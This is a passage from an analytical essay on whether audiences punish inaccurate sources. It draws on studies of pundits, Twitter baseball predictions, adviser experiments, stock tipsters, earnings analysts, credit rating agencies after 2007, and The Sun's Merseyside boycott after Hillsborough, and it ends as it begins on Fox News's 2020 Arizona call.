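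The shortage of testable forecasts also makes it very slow to learn which pundits are any good. The pundits in the Australian study made 107 appearances, and a typical pundit produced a testable forecast in about one appearance in five. A viewer who starts out undecided about whether a commentator is right 65% of the time or only half the time would need about 50 forecasts, on average, to reach odds of ten to one. If the commentator appears every week, that takes roughly five years, and the viewer has to write everything down. A viewer who doesn't bother loses very little, because they would almost never have noticed inaccuracy anyway.

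Forecasters can make excuses even when a definite forecast fails. Metaxas and Leigh, following the journalist Dan Gardner, mention the "almost right" and "wait and see" defences. Share tips are especially easy to defend because there is no final date on which to judge them.

### What Twitter followers rewarded

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, studied baseball predictions because baseball games have a final date. Starting a week before the 2012 play-offs, the two economics students at Washington State University collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. From over a billion tweets, they extracted 1.6 million predictions by matching phrases. They measured confidence by the verb, using an existing ranking of words by strength. Predicting that one team would "destroy" another counted as confident, but predicting that it would "beat" the other did not. Accounts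 that claimed expertise in sport counted as professional if Twitter had verified them and as amateur if it had not.

Smith and Wooten then estimated how an account's number of followers varied with its accuracy and its confidence, allowing for the account's age, its activity and how often it tweeted. The university's press release, *For pundits, it's better to be confident than correct* (2013), gives these figures:

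| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that came true | 47% | 45% |
| Confidence rating | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Extra followers for perfect accuracy | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| Extra followers for maximal confidence | nearly 17% | nearly 20% |

Accuracy attracted followers, but confidence attracted far more, and a pundit can sound more confident by changing a verb. More confident amateurs also had larger followings, even though they have no network or newspaper to please, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the audience and not the media.

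The "extra followers" are differences between accounts, however. The study did not track whether accounts gained followers after a bold tweet or lost them after a wrong one, so it does not measure punishment. Causation could also run the other way, if having a large audience makes people write more boldly. A strong verb may attract followers because it is funny or shows loyalty to a team, without persuading anyone that the prediction is more likely to be right. Smith and Wooten say they measured only how confident a tweet sounded.

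The method probably also understates the value of accuracy. The listed professional accounts made between 9 and 39 predictions each. Over 13 predictions, a coin-flipper's score will typically miss 50% by about 14 percentage points, so most of the difference between two accounts is luck. People had been choosing whom to follow for years before those play-offs, and if they cared about accuracy, they judged it on a longer record, which a few weeks of baseball measures badly. If the accounts' true accuracy typically differed from the average by five points (an invented figure), the estimated effect would be about a ninth of the real one. The confidence estimate is less affected because the listed accounts differed widely in style, with between 11% and 53% of their predictions worded strongly.

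So the ratio of 17 to 3.4 is a poor guide to how much more people care about confidence than accuracy. The accuracy figures are more reliable. Professionals who were wrong more often than a coin flip would be kept large followings, even though everyone learns the results the same night. But a fan loses nothing by following a bad baseball forecaster, and even a good one can't do much better than chance.

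### Why confident advisers lose standing in the laboratory

Experiments in which people learn about errors seem to give the opposite answer. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people believed the unconfident witness more, according to The Psychologist. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy explained credibility by itself. Credibility depended on whether a witness had been confident only when she had good reason to be.

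This is close to what Bayes' rule requires, since an error should lower trust more when the source was surer. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, argue that a speaker who sounds certain accepts a loss of reputation if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. On this view, misplaced confidence backfires because listeners hold the speaker to that commitment. A pundit whose errors go unnoticed keeps the extra credibility and avoids the loss of reputation.

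In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when errors are harder to see. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each got advice from one of four fictional advisers, who had supposedly seen the whole body. Two advisers averaged 95% confidence and two averaged 30%. In each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and a better estimate raised their chance of winning $100.

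Under these conditions, the confident and accurate adviser gained from confidence, and the confident and inaccurate one received low ratings for credibility. The evidence against the inaccurate adviser was overwhelming, because someone who truthfully claims to be right 95% of the time would miss five in a row about once in three million attempts, while someone who truthfully claims only 30% would do so about one time in six. A pundit's audience is unlikely to see such an unbroken run of errors.

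In a second study, participants either could not find out how accurate their adviser was or had to pay to find out. Confident advisers were now influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less willing people were to buy the adviser's performance record. Confidence therefore makes people more likely to believe a poor source and less likely to check it. This lowers an overconfident source's chance of being caught, which weakens its incentive to be accurate.

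Attention also affects how well people judge calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and colleagues found that adults marked down badly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not. Adults became worse at using calibration when they had to do a second task at the same time, as people often do while watching television. The way a speaker conveys confidence matters too. In the experiments reported in *Verbal Versus Nonverbal Overconfidence*, people turned against advisers who had expressed unjustified confidence in words, but not against those who had shown it only by manner, perhaps because a firm voice and a steady gaze don't assert anything that can be false.

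In a 2011 experiment that again used guesses of people's weight, Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore tested whether competition improves advice by letting buyers switch to a better adviser. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reposted a press account of the study. In each of eight rounds, volunteers bought advice from one of four advisers, knowing how confident each one was but not what the advice would be. The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and the advisers responded by claiming more and more precision. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only choose whether to buy from a single adviser. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Competition made the advice worse because buyers saw confidence before every purchase and accuracy only afterwards.

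The buyers in that experiment knew about the errors and had money at stake, but they still favored confident sources, so showing people errors is not always enough. In the witness and photograph experiments, confidence stopped helping a source when people saw that source make errors that clearly contradicted its claims. Radzevick and Moore's buyers had to choose again in every round, faced with new confident claims, much as a pundit's audience does each week.

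### Public scoreboards

If audiences lack only information, a public track record should help. PunditTracker, a website launched shortly before Smith and Wooten's article appeared, graded about 120 American pundits from A to F. It gave extra credit for unlikely predictions that came true, using betting odds to decide what was unlikely. Jim Cramer, the television stock-picker whose style had inspired Smith and Wooten, and the columnist George Will both got an F, while the economist Nouriel Roubini got an A+. The site could show viewers which pundits deserved an audience, but only if they looked up the grades.

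The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, doubted that audiences would care much about pundits' accuracy. He argued that people also use pundits for entertainment, to feel connected to impressive people and to have something to quote to their friends, and that an accuracy record adds little to any of these. A reporter had told him that a large media firm in Washington abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers were not interested. This account is second-hand, and the firm may have had other reasons. Hanson wanted people to respect bets, so that a commentator who refused one would be embarrassed. But when the statistician Nate Silver offered a television host a $1,000 charity bet on the 2012 election, the public editor of *The New York Times*, which published his blog, criticized Silver.

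In the same exchange, the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on the ground that much useful prediction is conditional. In 1968 Milton Friedman correctly argued from simple principles that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down, but he did not publish quarterly inflation forecasts that could be scored. Scoring forecasts would miss much of what an audience reasonably values in such a person. It would also miss errors in his conditional predictions, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt.

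Scores could still help audiences tell small errors from large ones. Before the 2016 election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance, and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Under the earlier example's assumptions, audiences should have lost only a little trust in a forecaster who said 70%, while their belief that a forecaster who said 98% was well calibrated should have fallen from 80% to 14%. People who remember only that the forecasters got 2016 wrong punish the careful ones too much and the overconfident ones too little.

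Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi publish numerical forecasts that can be checked against later events, so they avoid the vagueness of the Australian panellists. But their accuracy doesn't show whether scoring changes how audiences behave. Testing that would require comparing pundits' viewers, followers or fees before and after people saw the scores. Markets can also punish errors without an audience. A trader who pays 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens loses the 70 cents if it doesn't, a risk that a commentator who never trades doesn't take.

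## Stock tipsters, analysts and credit rating agencies

Investors who act on bad advice lose money, as do traders who bet wrong in prediction markets. Investors can also check the advice, because exchanges publish prices every day and companies report earnings several times a year. If audiences punish inaccuracy anywhere, they should do so in finance. In practice, whether they do depends heavily on who pays the source and whether anyone has tallied its record where investors can see it.

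### Tips on StockTwits

StockTwits is a social network where people post short messages about particular shares. In *Finfluencers* (short for "financial influencers"), Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024) scored 72 million messages by over 29,000 of its users. The median user had ten followers, although the most popular had nearly 490,000.

Software from the data company Bloomberg labelled each message positive, negative or neutral. For each day a user was positive about a share, Kakhbod and colleagues took the share's return over the next 20 trading days and subtracted the return expected from how it usually moves with the market and a few other common factors. They reversed the sign when the user was negative. The average over all of a user's opinions is roughly what a follower would have gained or lost, relative to the market, in a month. For the average user, it was a loss of 0.67%.

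These averages mix skill with luck. The chance error in the median user's average was about 2.9 percentage points a month, more than most people could hope to gain by skill. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore assumed that there are three kinds of users: the skilled, whose tips beat the market in the long run, the unskilled, whose tips make no difference, and the "antiskilled", whose tips lose money so reliably that a follower would do better to do the opposite. They modelled each user's record as true skill plus chance error, with larger errors for users with noisier records, and estimated the mixture that best fitted all the records. In the best fit, 28% of users were skilled, 17% unskilled and 55% antiskilled. Following the skilled would have earned about 2.6% a month more than the market, and following the antiskilled would have lost about 2.3%.

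The percentages describe users as a group, and the model can seldom classify an individual. Suppose a user's tips have beaten the market by 3% a month, an exceptional record, with the median amount of noise. The fitted estimates give him only about a 43% chance of being skilled and a 37% chance of being antiskilled. If he had posted eight times as many opinions with the same result, the noise would shrink to about a third of its size and his chance of being skilled would rise to 96%.

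Skilled users had fewer followers than other users. Kakhbod and colleagues counted followers in February 2018, after the last message they had scored, so they did not measure skill and popularity over the same months. Skilled users also posted less often and tended to go against recent price moves and the mood on the site. Antiskilled users were persistently optimistic and chased shares that had just risen.

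Kakhbod and colleagues conclude that followers could identify skilled users from habits such as how often they post and how positive their opinions are, but either don't know how or don't want to. These habits are weak clues, though. By their estimates, somebody who posts ten times as often is about three percentage points less likely to be skilled, and a user whose every opinion is positive is six points less likely to be skilled than one whose every opinion is negative. A follower who used both clues would still be mostly guessing, and followers could not see the estimates of skill. Bad tipsters therefore seem to be popular more because followers don't notice errors than because they don't care about them. As with the baseball tweets, follower counts on a single date can't show whether anybody left after a bad tip.

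Vetting contributors before they publish may improve accuracy more than leaving the choice to followers. Kakhbod and colleagues cite separate estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that vets its contributors, can predict returns, and that 94% of professional analysts can. But they also cite a study in which StockTwits users outperformed those on Seeking Alpha.

### A platform that shows every trade

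Hull and Qi's *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment* studies a Nordic platform where followers can see much more. The platform opened in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in 2014 and is affiliated with a large online broker. Members' trades appear on their profiles automatically, with times and prices, and stay there even after a member leaves. Members must sign up with an official electronic ID, so nobody can abandon a bad record and start again under another name. Hull and Qi collected about 5.7 million trades by 32,000 users and 160,000 links between followers and the people they followed.

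On this platform, people with better past performance had more followers. People who traded more also had more followers, as did men. Investors preferred to follow somebody who spoke their language or lived in their country.

The public record probably explains some of the difference from StockTwits. But Hull and Qi measured past performance, which includes luck, while Kakhbod and colleagues estimated skill with the luck taken out. Investors who simply followed last year's lucky winners would produce the Nordic result too. The Nordic members also have their own money in the trades they show, which could explain some of the difference.

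Following somebody on the platform affects what people do with their savings. The platform makes each new member follow a few accounts from a list that changes over time, so the accounts a member starts with are close to random. Hull and Qi used this to separate the influence of an account from the tendency of similar people to follow one another. Following an account roughly doubled the overlap between the two people's holdings and nearly tripled the overlap between their sales, but increased the overlap between their purchases by only 18%. On average, followers traded a day after the person they followed. They copied selectively, matching holdings of index funds but not of riskier products that use borrowed money.

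Followers were slow to leave, however. When Hull and Qi collected the network again in 2025, 71% of the links they had seen in 2023 were still there, so about 16% broke each year. They found no clear sign that followers increasingly dropped the accounts they had followed longest. A visible record may therefore guide people's choice of whom to follow without making them leave when the record gets worse. The survival rate does not prove this, because it does not show whether the broken links were to worse traders. Followers also lose nothing by keeping a link, and a disappointed follower can ignore the notifications without clicking "Unfollow".

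Some of the popular accounts later disclosed ties to the company that manages the platform. The owners of these accounts held and traded more of the broker's own products, and traded in ways that brought the platform more fees, but did not earn better risk-adjusted returns. Their income depended partly on something other than their followers' success, as a professional analyst's usually does.

### Analysts and the reward for optimism

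Brokerage houses employ analysts to forecast companies' earnings. The companies later report their actual earnings, so employers can check every forecast, whereas television producers can't check most of what their guests say. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' forecasts with their later job moves and found that relatively accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a high-status house, so inaccuracy can hurt an analyst's career.

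Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to make a favourable job move. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering companies whose shares their own brokerage house underwrote (sold to investors for a fee). The same shift occurred across the profession during the stock market boom around the turn of the century, when investors had particular reason to want sober forecasts. Hong and Kubik infer that brokerage houses reward analysts who promote stocks. Their evidence is a correlation, part of which could arise because optimistic people interview better, but that would not explain why it is stronger where underwriting fees are at stake.

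In an earlier draft titled *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Kubik, Solomon and Hong (1998) found that older analysts published their forecasts earlier than younger ones and strayed further from the consensus. They interpreted this as a sign that people without an established reputation avoid risk, much like the forecasters in the Bocconi experiment who reported the more likely colour whatever they saw.

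Some analysts improve their accuracy by biasing their forecasts at the right times. *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management* (Ke and Yu, 2006) covers the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, the American rule of 2000 that stopped companies from giving news to favoured analysts first. Analysts who started with an optimistic forecast and cut it to a pessimistic one just before the earnings announcement were more accurate and less likely to be fired. Ke and Yu's explanation is that company managers like high expectations early and a target they can beat at the end, and gave information to analysts who provided both. An investor who judged these analysts only by accuracy would have approved of them without learning how they got their information.

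Measured accuracy can also understate how useful an analyst is. If one analyst's forecasts are always four cents a share too low, and another's are two cents off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the second is more accurate. But an investor who knows the first one's habit can add four cents and be exactly right, so clients who tolerate this kind of inaccuracy are behaving sensibly. *Analyst forecast consistency* reports that consistent analysts were less likely to be demoted and more likely to be nominated as All-Star analysts, a title investors vote on. Analysts seem to know this, since they deliberately forecast low to make their errors more regular, even when this makes their stated forecasts less accurate. The benefit of consistency was greater where more of the investors were institutions, such as pension funds, which have the staff to work out an analyst's habits.

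### The failure of the AAA ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, from AAA down to speculative grades, or junk. Investors use the grades, but the borrower who issues the bond pays for them. The three dominant agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch. In the mid-2000s they earned record revenues by rating mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of a pool of home loans, and collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage such securities. Banks engineered many of these securities to receive AAA ratings.

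In July 2007 the agencies began to downgrade these products in large numbers. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) reports that within two years they had downgraded 90% of the AAA-rated CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007, and had moved 80% to junk. Historically, far fewer than 1% of AAA ratings had fallen that far. Investigators later found that senior managers had known by early 2007 that downgrades were due. A Moody's executive said that the errors made the firm look incompetent or as if it had "sold our soul to the devil for revenue", or a bit of both.

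By Bayes' rule, trust in these ratings should fall sharply. Nearly all the products depended on the same American housing market, so their failures do not amount to thousands of separate errors. But even one failure on that scale is far more likely from an agency with poor methods than from one with good ones.

The errors were also worst where the fees were highest. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Between 2000 and 2008, products built from pools of loans were Moody's largest source of revenue, and they defaulted unusually often at every grade. Public bodies' bonds brought in the least revenue and defaulted much less often than other bonds with the same rating. Fees are not the only possible explanation. The loan products were new and hard to model, and a city can raise taxes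 to repay its debts.

The agencies nevertheless kept their hold on the market. According to deHaan, the three still controlled 97% of the regulated US rating industry in 2013, six years after the downgrades began. The Congressional Research Service (2024) put their share of revenue at 91% as of March 2024. These figures may measure different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean the agencies lost market share. A press release from Egan-Jones, a small rival, cites SEC figures in which S&P accounted for half of all 2.11 million ratings and Moody's for 31.7%.

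Part of the explanation is that customers could hardly leave. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers must hold, and its staff recognised only the three dominant agencies. Over the next 25 years the SEC added four more, without defining how an agency could qualify. Many investment funds also have rules that refer to ratings. A company that wants to sell a bond therefore needs a rating, whatever anyone thinks of the agencies. Until 2010 the agencies were also largely immune from civil lawsuits over failed ratings. In terms of the reputation condition, cutting quality put very little of their future profit at risk.

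### What lenders did with the ratings

Stated trust in the rating agencies had collapsed by 2008, when Congressman Chris Shays told their heads that he couldn't imagine any investor trusting them. To find out how people acted, deHaan examined banks and other lenders, who have a real alternative to ratings because they can get private information from the companies they lend to. The study covered ratings of ordinary non-financial companies, which different departments of the agencies produce.

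These corporate ratings ranked companies by risk better during and after the crisis than before it. On other measures, such as how often ratings were reversed and how early they warned of a default, deHaan found either an improvement or no change. But lenders relied on the ratings less after the crisis. In a sample of 4,022 loans made before and after it, the connection between a company's rating and its interest rate became weaker. Lenders also became less likely to use credit ratings in clauses that adjust a loan's interest rate as the borrower's condition changes. They used accounting figures as much as before, so they had not come to rely less on public information in general.

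deHaan's interpretation is that the failed mortgage ratings damaged trust in corporate ratings, because both carry the same brand and the same letters. That is punishment, but lenders applied it to a product that had done nothing to deserve it. Some spillover is reasonable, since a firm that would sell a grade in one department might sell it in another. The corporate ratings had a good record of their own, however, and lenders could have consulted it.

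The loss was also temporary. In the second half of 2011 and 2012, interest rates began to follow ratings more closely again. The use of ratings in the adjustment clauses also seemed to recover, but that could easily be chance.

Fitch suffered less than its larger rivals, S&P and Moody's, although there is little evidence that its ratings were any better. It had rated fewer mortgage products, and *The Wall Street Journal* published 1.7 articles a year about it during and after the crisis, compared with 24.8 about S&P and 29.8 about Moody's. The penalty seems to have depended on how much money investors lost by relying on an agency and how often they read about its failures.

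Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) also found that prices responded less to corporate ratings, but attributed the decline to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which they think frightened the agencies into giving low ratings to sound companies. In deHaan's wider set of tests, the quality of ratings did not fall, which favours the reputational explanation. DeHaan acknowledges that a change in the lenders' appetite for risk could also have contributed. So could the government's efforts in those years to make federal rules depend less on ratings.

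Agencies improved their corporate ratings without losing much income. They had done the same starting in 2002, after critics attacked them for being slow to spot trouble at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Both times, politicians were holding hearings and drafting laws. This suggests that the agencies were responding to the threat of regulation, though firms worried about their reputations would have acted the same way.

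### How S&P won back its customers

S&P did lose customers in one part of the ratings market in 2011, and its response shows what can happen when the customers and the audience are different people. That part was "fusion" deals, which are bonds that pay investors out of a mix of a few large commercial mortgages and many small ones, on properties such as offices and shopping centres. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) reconstructs the episode.

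In December 2010 S&P changed how it calculated whether a property's income covers its loan payments. The new method tended to require a smaller cushion against losses, but the reports S&P gave investors still showed figures from the old one. In July 2011, after investors asked questions about a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal, S&P discovered the inconsistency and withdrew its preliminary ratings at the last moment. This delayed the sale for weeks and angered both the investors and the banks. For more than a year, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal, though its business in other commercial mortgage bonds continued as before.

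This was a much harsher penalty than the three agencies had faced for the mortgage crisis, but it is not clear that S&P was being punished for inaccuracy. Although it had misinformed investors, the deal stopped because S&P withdrew ratings it no longer stood behind, and an agency that had kept quiet might not have lost its customers.

In September 2012 S&P published new criteria that gave its analysts more discretion, and some people in the market called them lenient. Within weeks JP Morgan hired S&P and three other agencies to rate a fusion deal. Each deal consists of layers, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Each tranche gets its own grade, usually from several agencies. Baghai and Becker tested whether S&P had become more generous by comparing its grade with those of Moody's and Fitch on the same tranche, which held the quality of the underlying loans constant.

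From 2008 until July 2011, S&P never differed from the other two agencies on any tranche of a fusion deal. After its return, its grades were on average about a tenth of a notch higher, where a notch is one step on the scale, such as from AA to AA+. Excluding the safest tranches, most of which get AAA from every agency, the difference was between a fifth and a quarter of a notch. It appeared only in large deals and deals from the biggest issuers, whose business was worth the most. There was no such change in other commercial mortgage bonds.

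S&P then recovered part of the business. Relative to its rivals' shares, its share of deals was about 28 percentage points higher after September 2012 than during the shutout, though still well below its old level. The published article, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), also concludes that S&P eased its standards relative to the other agencies while it partly recovered.

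S&P rated only 32 of the 153 fusion deals in the sample, and Baghai and Becker cannot rule out that it regained customers by cutting its prices. They compared S&P's grades with those of other agencies, not with later defaults, so they can't show that the higher grades were wrong. They also point out that a tenth of a notch is small, which could mean that commercial pressure has only a modest effect. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for S&P to have become more generous only in the segment it had lost, and only towards its most valuable customers.

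In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating fusion deals for a year, and S&P paid about $58 million to settle the SEC's charges. Losing business had given S&P a reason to please issuers, but regulators can punish a misleading source without creating that incentive.

More competition does not necessarily solve the problem, because it gives buyers alternatives but also reduces the profits that keep sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's model. Baghai and Becker note that the results for ratings are mixed. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition increased, while Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that the ratings of insurance companies improved after a newcomer challenged a monopoly. The difference may lie in who reads the ratings, since the main users of insurance company ratings are ordinary people choosing life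 insurance, or in whether the newcomer faced one established agency or two.

The worry has since moved to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, had warned that ratings of private loans may be systematically inflated. The report appears in documents that the European Union's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published with a consultation response.

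## Two news audiences that left: The Sun on Merseyside and Fox News in 2020

A newspaper reader, unlike a bond issuer, can easily switch by buying a different paper the next morning. The Sun's readers around Liverpool left quickly and in large numbers in 1989, as did some of Fox News's viewers after the 2020 American election. The Sun, then Britain's most widely read tabloid, had printed lies about Liverpool football fans. Fox News, the largest conservative channel in the United States, had correctly reported that Joe Biden won Arizona.

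### The Hillsborough story

On 15 April 1989 Liverpool played Nottingham Forest at Hillsborough, a football stadium in Sheffield. The police opened the exit gates to let in a crowd of Liverpool supporters, the pens inside overfilled, and 97 people died as a result of the crush. Four days later The Sun's front page, headlined "The Truth", falsely accused fans of picking the pockets of the dead, urinating on police officers and beating up constables who were giving the kiss of life. A Sheffield news agency had supplied the story, based on claims by police officers and a Conservative MP.

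VICE's *Liverpool Vs The Sun* describes women burning copies of the paper in the street in Kirkby, just outside Liverpool. Liverpool supporters and their families stopped buying it, as did fans of the rival club Everton, and many newsagents stopped stocking it. In replies to complaints, the managing editor wrote that if a boycott was the consequence of a free press, the paper would have to accept it. Liverpool's manager at the time, Kenny Dalglish, recalled that the Sun's editor, Kelvin MacKenzie, phoned him to ask how to put things right. Dalglish told him to print "We lied" in type as large as the headline "The Truth", and MacKenzie said he couldn't.

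The Sun apologised in 2004, 2012 and 2016. The 2004 apology came when people in Liverpool turned on Wayne Rooney, a young Everton player, for selling his story to the paper. In Press Gazette's *The Sun gives full apology to Merseyside* (2004), an assistant editor said bereaved families had told him they would never forgive the paper, even if it apologised on page one every day for a week.

### How many readers The Sun lost

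Daily sales of The Sun on Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, are usually said to have fallen from about 55,000 to 12,000, or by 78%. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, attribute this figure to *The Guardian* and warn that nobody can verify it independently, because The Sun does not release sales by county. The publisher also declined to give BBC News regional figures for *Liverpool's 23-year boycott of The Sun newspaper*. The 12,000 figure dates back to at least 2004, when The Independent gave it as sales in Liverpool. New Statesman (2012) gave the same number for Merseyside, which has about three times as many people as the city.

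Other estimates are much larger. VICE says sales on Merseyside fell from 524,000 to 320,000 overnight, and Press Gazette says the paper lost 200,000 sales in a week. The VICE figure can hardly be a count of copies. Merseyside has about 1.4 million people, so 524,000 copies a day would have been more than one for every three people, while nationally The Sun sold about one for every 16. The Independent's figure of 200,000 lost readers, rather than sales, is more believable, since nearly three people read each copy.

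Foos and Bischof found better evidence in British Social Attitudes, a yearly survey that asks people which newspaper they read. On Merseyside, the share who said they read The Sun fell from 18% before the disaster to 7% afterwards, while in the rest of northern England it did not change. With about 1.1 million adults in the county and nearly three readers per copy, this would mean a fall from roughly 70,000 copies a day to under 30,000. That would be a loss of about three in five readers, which is smaller than the newspapers' estimate. Only 908 of the survey's respondents lived on Merseyside, and some may have been embarrassed to admit they still read the paper.

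The Sun lost little of its national circulation over this. It sold about 3.6 million copies a day in 1992, so 43,000 lost copies would have been just over 1% of the total. Its readership fell 21% between 1992 and 2006, according to a table in the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Communications First Report*, compared with 25% for the ten largest dailies together and 49% for the *Daily Mirror* and its Scottish sister paper. These figures start three years after the disaster, so they would miss a brief national reaction, but they show no lasting one.

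VICE also repeats an estimate by Chris Horrie, who co-wrote a history of the paper, that the boycott cost its owner £15 million a month in 1989 prices. If the paper lost 43,000 copies a day, each lost copy would have had to bring in more than £13. The paper sold for well under £1, and advertising could not have added nearly enough to make up the difference.

### What two studies made of the boycott

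Foos and Bischof studied whether newspapers change people's political opinions, not whether people trust newspapers. This is hard to test because people choose papers they already agree with. The boycott avoided that problem because Merseyside gave up a newspaper hostile to the European Union for reasons unrelated to Europe. They took the change in support for leaving the EU on Merseyside after 1989 and subtracted the change in the rest of the North over the same period. In their preferred model, the boycott reduced support for leaving by 11 percentage points.

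That drop in Euroscepticism is large, given that readership also fell by 11 points. Unless former readers influenced other people, nearly all of them would have had to change sides. UnHerd raised a version of this objection against an early draft. It also pointed out that Euroscepticism on Merseyside had been falling before 1989, and that Manchester, where people still read The Sun, voted Remain in 2016 by a larger margin than Liverpool did. The Manchester comparison is weaker than it looks because Foos and Bischof's claim is about how much opinion changed, and two cities can end up with similar opinions after starting far apart. Foos and Bischof also found that opinion on Merseyside had moved in parallel with the rest of the North before the Hillsborough disaster.

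A later study, *Did the Sun boycott make Liverpool more leftwing?* (da Silva, 2025), used a stricter comparison. It compared the change in views among the Sun's core audience in Liverpool, mostly lower working-class people, with the change among other Liverpudlians and among people in similar parts of northern England. Former readers came to see the Labour Party as less extreme, supported it more, and became more favourable to trade unions. Their views on European integration moved less, which casts some doubt on the size of the earlier result. Trinity College Dublin's *Sun newspaper boycott made people in Liverpool more left wing, study shows* (2025) reports that the largest effect was on how people perceived the parties' positions.

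Whatever the boycott's political effects, both studies found a large, local drop in readership. Da Silva estimates that The Sun's circulation on Merseyside fell to about a quarter of its previous level, and found no similar shift in neighbouring areas.

The boycott has also lasted. Early in 2021 Foos and Bischof telephoned newsagents in three counties and asked what they sold, without mentioning Hillsborough. In the city of Liverpool 86% did not sell The Sun, and on Merseyside as a whole 62% did not, compared with about 10% in neighbouring Lancashire and Cheshire. Only a quarter of the shops answered, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. People born after 1972, who were 16 or younger at the time of the disaster, avoided the paper even more than older people did. Most of them can't have been buying it in 1989, so they must have learned the boycott from others.

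### Inaccuracy, insult or organisation

False reporting alone does not seem to explain why readers left *The Sun*, since they did not abandon every paper that printed the allegations. Many of the allegations had appeared the day before in the *Sheffield Star*, according to Press Gazette. The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, lists *The Times*, the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Mirror* among the papers that ran articles apparently based on the same agency report. Yet the *Mirror* gained the most from the boycott, as many readers switched to it from *The Sun*. By 2021 it was selling 34 copies a day per newsagent on Merseyside, twice as many as in the neighbouring counties.

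Press Gazette judges that The Sun went much further than any other newspaper in presenting the claims as fact. An editor of a Liverpool fans' podcast told VICE that other papers soon ran very different stories, while The Sun defended its own. Jewell (2016), in *Finally, the truth about Hillsborough*, also mentions the headline's certainty and the late apologies, along with MacKenzie's cockiness and the paper's support for Margaret Thatcher. Politics can't have been the main reason readers left, since The Sun had backed Thatcher for years before 1989 and nearly a fifth of people on Merseyside read it anyway. A reaction against the paper's certainty fits the laboratory experiments, in which people turned against advisers who had put unjustified confidence into words.

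The Sun seems to have lost readers over confident falsehoods only when they injured someone. Foos and Bischof note that the paper became famous for inventing stories about the EU, such as a plan to ban bendy bananas, and that the European Commission eventually ran a website to debunk them. Readership in the rest of the North still held steady. A reader who believes a false story about bananas loses nothing, but people in Liverpool had relatives and neighbours among the Hillsborough dead and the fans The Sun accused. Index on Censorship's *"Don't Buy The Sun" campaign gathers momentum* (2017) describes a city that took the story as an insult to everyone in it, and The Conversation's *Why The Sun newspaper will never shine in Liverpool* calls it a defamation of the innocent dead.

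The insult was also unusually easy to recognize as false, because thousands of people who had been at the match came home to Liverpool and could say what they had seen. The paper's name was on the front page, so nobody was likely to blame the wrong source.

Local organisation probably does more to explain why the boycott lasted than why it began. The Hillsborough Justice Campaign, which supplied posters and stickers, dates from 1998, nine years after people burned the paper in Kirkby. Shops mattered earlier, because a reader in 1989 had to buy the paper over a counter, in front of neighbours, from a newsagent who also lived there. One newsagent told Foos and Bischof that the last time the shop tried selling The Sun, people threw things. Another, who had moved from London without knowing the history, told Index on Censorship that he stopped selling it after customers complained.

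Once shops stop stocking a paper, low sales no longer show what each reader thinks of it. Online searches are more private, and they show a smaller gap. Google searches for The Sun are about 40% lower in Liverpool than in London, Oxford or Cambridge, whereas shops on Merseyside sell only a quarter to a third as many copies as shops in the neighbouring counties. The comparison is rough because Google reports only relative volumes, but it suggests that social pressure accounts for part of the fall in print sales. Liverpool still has the lowest search share for the paper of any British city, so many people there avoid it in private too.

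### Fox News and the Arizona call

On election night, 3 November 2020, Fox News became the first news organisation to declare that Joe Biden had beaten Donald Trump in Arizona. Trump and many of his supporters were furious. Bauder (2023) reports in the Associated Press article *Weak ratings make good journalists do bad things* that Fox fell from first to third among the news networks between the election and Biden's inauguration on 20 January. The prime-time audience of Newsmax, a smaller channel that took a more favourable view of Trump's claims of fraud, rose from 58,000 in the week before the election to 568,000 in the week after.

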